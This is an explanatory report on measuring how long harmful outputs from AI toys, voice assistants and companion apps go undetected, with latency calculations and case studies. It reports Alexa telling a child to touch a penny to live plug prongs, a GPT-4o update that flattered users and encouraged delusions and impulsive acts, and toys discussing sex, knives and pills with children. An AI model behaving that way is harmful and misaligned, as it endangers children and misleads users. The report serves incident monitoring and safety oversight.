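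A fault can also disappear before anyone recognises it. Version 15 happened to remove this one 12 days before anyone did. The maker still needs to find the cause, because a later version could accidentally bring the fault back.

The date of the first harmful output is always provisional, since a search of the log may turn up an earlier case. The date also depends on how long the maker keeps its log. A maker that deletes everything after seven days will never find a first case more than a week old, so its measured latencies will look short even if the harm began earlier. It should write "at least" before any latency whose earliest known case is close to the start of the log. The date of the change sets an upper limit on the latency. Version 14 went live on 1 March, so the true latency can't be more than 23 days.

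### Who can calculate each interval

| Interval | Maker | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced to first harmful output | Yes, with version records and a long enough log | Only from the maker's records | No |
| First harmful output to first signal | Yes, with the same records | Only from the maker's records | No |
| First signal to recognition | Yes, if it notes when each flag or complaint arrived and who opened it | Only from the maker's records | Sometimes, if the person who complained publishes the date |
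| Recognition to containment | Yes | From the maker's records, or roughly from announcements | Roughly, from announcements |
| Containment to verified repair | Yes | Yes, by ordering or running tests | Roughly, by retesting |

Outsiders can usually measure only the later intervals. In the Bondu case, the public knows that the exposed console went offline about two hours after the researchers' first email, but not how long it had been open to strangers before that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep incident records internal, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the developers accountable. If a maker keeps no log, even a regulator with full legal powers can't recover the early dates.

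### How long each kind of check takes

The average wait for the first confirmed case is 1 divided by the number of harmful conversations the company confirms per day. The invented product's reviewers read 200 random conversations a day and confirm an average of 0.02 harmful ones, so their average wait is 50 days. If they read 200 flagged conversations a day instead, the average number they confirm per day is 200 times the monitor's precision.

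Suppose all 20 of the day's harmful conversations are of one kind, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| How the company finds out | Confirmed per day | Average wait | Harmful conversations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random readings | 0.02 | 50 days | 1,000 |
| 200 flags, 90% recall | 1.8 | Half a day | 11 |
| 200 flags, 5% recall | 0.1 | 10 days | 200 |
| 200 flags, 1% recall | 0.02 | 50 days | 1,000 |
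| Parents report one case in 100, three weeks late | 0.2 | 26 days | 520 |
| A yearly outside test that catches the fault | Does not apply | 6 months | 3,650 |

If a monitor has 90% recall for a harm, its makers probably knew about that harm. A recall of 5% is more realistic for a harm they didn't expect, such as bad advice in a cheerful voice. When recall falls to 1%, the same as the false-positive rate, the monitor flags harmful conversations no more often than harmless ones. The flagged conversations then contain the same share of harm as the rest, so reading them is no better than reading conversations at random, and it is worse if recall falls below 1%.

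When a harm is rare and there are more flags than reviewers can read, reviewing flagged outputs finds the harm faster than reviewing random ones, by a factor of roughly recall divided by the false-positive rate. That factor is 90 for the known harm and 5 for the unexpected one. A maker could therefore find the unexpected harm faster by reducing false flags, even if recall stayed the same.

If reviewers read one in every 1,000 conversations at random, an average of 1,000 harmful conversations will take place by the time they read their first harmful one. That average is the same however common the fault is, but a rarer fault takes longer to reach it. A maker should therefore report detection latency in harmful conversations as well as in days.

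The half-day estimate is slightly low because it leaves out the time a flag waits for review. If the monitor runs overnight and reviewers read its flags the next day, the wait is closer to a day and a half, and about 30 harmful conversations will have taken place by then. Parents' reports face a longer delay. Parents would report one case every five days on average, but if each report takes as long to reach an investigator as the father's did, the first will arrive on about day 26.

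The company can also divide its 200 daily readings between flags and a random sample:

| Daily readings | Wait at 90% recall | Wait at 5% recall | Wait at zero recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flags | Half a day | 10 days | Forever |
| 100 flags and 100 random | 1 day | 17 days | 100 days |
| 200 random | 50 days | 50 days | 50 days |

An even split seems worth the delay. The company will discover a known harm about half a day later, but it will eventually find a harm that its monitor can't detect at all.

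If a yearly outside test always catches a fault, it does so an average of six months after the fault begins, because the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests. If the fault appears in 5% of relevant sessions and the testers run ten, each test has a 40% chance of catching it, and the average wait rises to two years. The invented product would have about 14,600 harmful conversations in that time.

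### The Alexa penny challenge

One of the best-known cases involving a voice assistant came to light because a parent was in the room. On 26 December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked her family's Echo speaker for a challenge. Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* reports that she had been doing physical challenges, some from a PE teacher on YouTube, and that the weather was bad. Alexa suggested pushing a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, overheard and shouted, "No, Alexa, no!"

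Alexa had taken the penny challenge from a community news site. Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* quotes the original passage, which ended with "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)". Alexa gave the instructions without the warning. The request for a challenge was harmless, so only a check on the reply could have caught the problem.

Livdahl posted a screenshot of the speaker's activity log on Twitter, so she had written evidence of the reply. According to The Verge (2021), she tweeted the next day that asking for a challenge no longer worked, and its reporters couldn't get a similar answer on 28 December. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) notes that the BBC published its story the same day, so Amazon had probably blocked the answer before most of the press coverage. The block seems to have been broad,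 because Alexa gave The Verge's reporters either no response or one from a very limited selection.

Amazon told the BBC that it "took swift action to fix it" as soon as it became aware of the error. The dates support this, since Amazon contained the error about a day after the first public signal. But the statement doesn't cover how long Alexa had been giving the answer. The penny challenge had circulated widely the year before, according to Republic World's *Amazon fixes issue after Alexa 'challenges' 10-year-old to put coin in plug*. Livdahl's daughter may have been the first child to hear it from Alexa, or others may have heard it months earlier with no adult nearby.

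Amazon kept Alexa recordings and transcripts by default at the time, so it could have searched for other requests that led to the same article. The press reports of its statement don't mention such a search.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

Of these faults, the one with the best-documented dates occurred in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI said the updated model could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

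OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes a timeline:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout began. It finished on Friday.
- The weekend: staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.
- Sunday 27 April: it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

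Detection took about three days from the start of the rollout, and the first containment came the same night. That is fast, but it excludes the period before the launch, when OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those users were probably the first to receive sycophantic replies, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the date.

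Some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and none of the tests OpenAI used in its launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

User ratings may also have helped cause the fault. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because people often like agreeable answers, a company that trains its model on users' approval and then uses approval to check the result is likely to miss this kind of fault, however many ratings it collects. Companion apps are especially at risk, because a lonely user may give the highest rating to a character that agrees with everything.

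The fault was quick to find largely because it was common. An equally bad fault that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 might have lasted until OpenAI replaced the model for some other reason.

OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If a toy maker's supplier also released an update without advance notice, the toy maker would have to use its own version records to work out when the fault began.

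### Cases with no known start

Pan (2024), in *From AI-powered bunnies to ‘live’ figures, startup reinvents smart toys*, reports that FoloToy's founders started the company in August 2023 and had partnered with more than a dozen toymakers by the following February. It is unknown whether or when its Kumma bear first said something harmful to a child, because the published conversations were with testers. By default, Kumma used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. If the fault came with the model, it could have lasted up to 18 months before PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, or only a few weeks if the bear was new.

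Walker reports in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that the trouble began almost as soon as PIRG started testing the bear. So the fault doesn't seem to have been hard to find, and most of the delay was probably spent waiting for someone to test it.

FoloToy had withdrawn its AI toys by 19 November, according to CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025). The date when OpenAI cut off FoloToy is less certain. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* puts it one day after PIRG's report, while OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), dated 20 November, puts it "earlier this week". The public can't settle the date of this event even though the press covered it closely, so it has little hope of dating a conversation in a child's bedroom.

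Most of the delay with Alilo's bunny came after the problem was detected, as the bunny stayed on Amazon for about a year after PIRG's first finding. The earliest known signs of harm from the companion app Replika were app-store reviews in which users complained of sexual harassment. Nobody outside the company knows when its staff first understood the problem.

| Case | First harmful output | First known signal | Who found it | Containment | Evidence of repair |
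|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa penny challenge | Unknown; 26 December 2021 at the latest | 26 December 2021 | A child's mother | By 27 December 2021 | Reporters couldn't reproduce it on 28 December |
| GPT-4o update | Probably in a user trial before 24 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | OpenAI's testers and staff, and users | Partly on 27 April; rollback from 28 April | Return to the previous version |
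| Kumma | Unknown | PIRG's tests, published on 13 November 2025 | PIRG | Sales stopped by 19 November 2025; unknown for bears already in homes | Much better result in November 2026 |
| Alilo's bunny | Unknown | PIRG's tests, published in December 2025 | PIRG | Amazon listing gone by early December 2026; unknown for bunnies already in homes | None; failed again in November 2026 |
| Replika | Unknown | Users' reviews, 2023 at the latest | Users | Unknown | Unknown |

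The GPT-4o update is the only case where we can estimate how long the fault went undetected, because it arrived with a dated release. For Alexa and Kumma, we know that the companies acted quickly once the problem was public, but not how long it took to find.

### Why a table of known cases misleads

A table of how long faults went undetected leaves out those nobody has found yet, and the faults that stay hidden longest are the most likely to be missing. Suppose ten faults begin on 1 January. Five are found after ten days each, and the other five are still unknown at the end of the year. The average latency of the known faults is ten days, but the true average for all ten is at least 187 days and will keep rising until someone finds the rest. A company that calculates its average only from faults it has found will underestimate latency in the same way, so it should revise old figures whenever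 an old fault is discovered.

How long a fault goes undetected also depends on when testers look for it. PIRG surveys the toy market every year, but it first included AI toys in 2025, according to Giella. Chatbot toys were already in development by early 2024, and PIRG's survey that year would not have covered any that had gone on sale. PIRG published its main findings on AI toys in November of both 2025 and 2026, when people were buying Christmas presents. This is a sensible time to warn shoppers, but if a toy maker introduces a fault in December, PIRG may not catch it until the next survey, 11 months later.

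Press interest also affects the dates, so a cluster of them may only mean that more people were looking. PIRG's findings about the Alilo bunny came a month after Kumma made headlines, and Landymore's *Toys With Emotions* introduced the bunny as "another" AI toy with the same problem. In November 2026, NBC's tests and PIRG's second survey appeared close together, and Tangermann reports that Amazon began removing toys about two weeks after PIRG's results.

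The cases also overrepresent faults that are shocking in a single quotation. If an AI character slowly discourages a teenager from seeing friends, no single sentence it writes would make a good headline, so the first public sign of harm may come years later or never.

### Research on reporting delays

Incident databases could provide better figures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, had about 1,200 incidents by October 2025. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long after an incident the reports in this database appeared. The average delay was 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), the median delay after 2021 was one day.

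These two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a mean and the other a median. The curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days, but a few very late reports pull the mean up to 170 days. Some of those late reports may be follow-up articles about old crashes, since the 75 incidents had 565 reports in total.

Both figures measure the delay between a known event and an article about it, so neither shows how long harm from a talking toy goes undetected. A car crash has witnesses and damage, so people usually know about it at once, even if a journalist writes about it months later. When a toy gives a child bad advice, often nobody recognises that anything has happened. If no article appears, the event never enters the database and has no delay to measure.

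Abraham and colleagues also checked the database against a much more complete record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019, the state received between 1 and 22 reports a month, while the database had at most four incidents a month and none in many months. The two monthly counts were barely correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be chance.

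In October 2023 the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in state records fell almost to zero, but activity in the incident database rose because of press coverage. Someone relying on the database would have concluded that the danger was growing while the cars were being taken off the road. Counts of AI toy incidents in late 2026 could mislead in the same way, since toys were in the news while retailers were removing them.

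Part of the reason is how incidents get into the database. Most contributors submit an incident after reading an article about it, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Some also search for cases with keywords or alerts. Either way, someone else has to discover the harm and report it publicly first.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor based on news articles. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) dates the Kumma case to 15 November 2025, two days after PIRG's report. Its AI-generated explanation describes direct harm to children, but the evidence came from testers. Anyone who took 15 November as the start of the harm would calculate that the toy's maker responded almost immediately. The monitor also lists Bondu's exposed transcripts, in OECD's *AI Toy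 Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, so a simple count of toy incidents would mix leaks with harmful speech.

Abraham and colleagues recommend deadlines for mandatory incident reports, from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. This would make the databases more complete and current. But a company can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, so a deadline would shorten the time to detection only if it made companies look harder for faults. Requiring all six dates in each report, while allowing "unknown" as an answer, could help more.

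### What official work exists, and what a maker can measure now

There appear to be no public, systematic measurements of how long harm from AI toys, voice assistants or companion apps goes undetected. The closest official work, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* from the US standards institute NIST (2026), covers deployed AI in general. It draws on three workshops and a literature review to describe gaps in how organisations monitor AI after release, and it reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A maker that finds no agreed method for measuring detection time has therefore not overlooked an obvious standard.

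A company can measure the delay between a sign of harm and someone recognizing it on its own, without waiting for a real fault. Once a week, at a random hour, someone outside the review team can run a planted harmful conversation through the real product and time how long it takes to reach a person who could switch off the chat. The slowest results matter most. If 45 of 50 drills take half an hour and five that fall at weekends take 50 hours, the median is half an hour and the average about five and a half hours, but a dangerous reply to a child on a Saturday could go unnoticed for two days.

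Drills can't show how long an unexpected fault would stay hidden, because whoever writes the test already knows what is wrong. For unexpected faults, the maker can instead review every real fault it has confirmed and record who found it. If outsiders found eight of the last ten, the maker's own monitoring is probably slow or aimed at the wrong things, even if every drill went well. A retailer or regulator can also ask for this list and compare it with published tests to see whether it omits any known faults.
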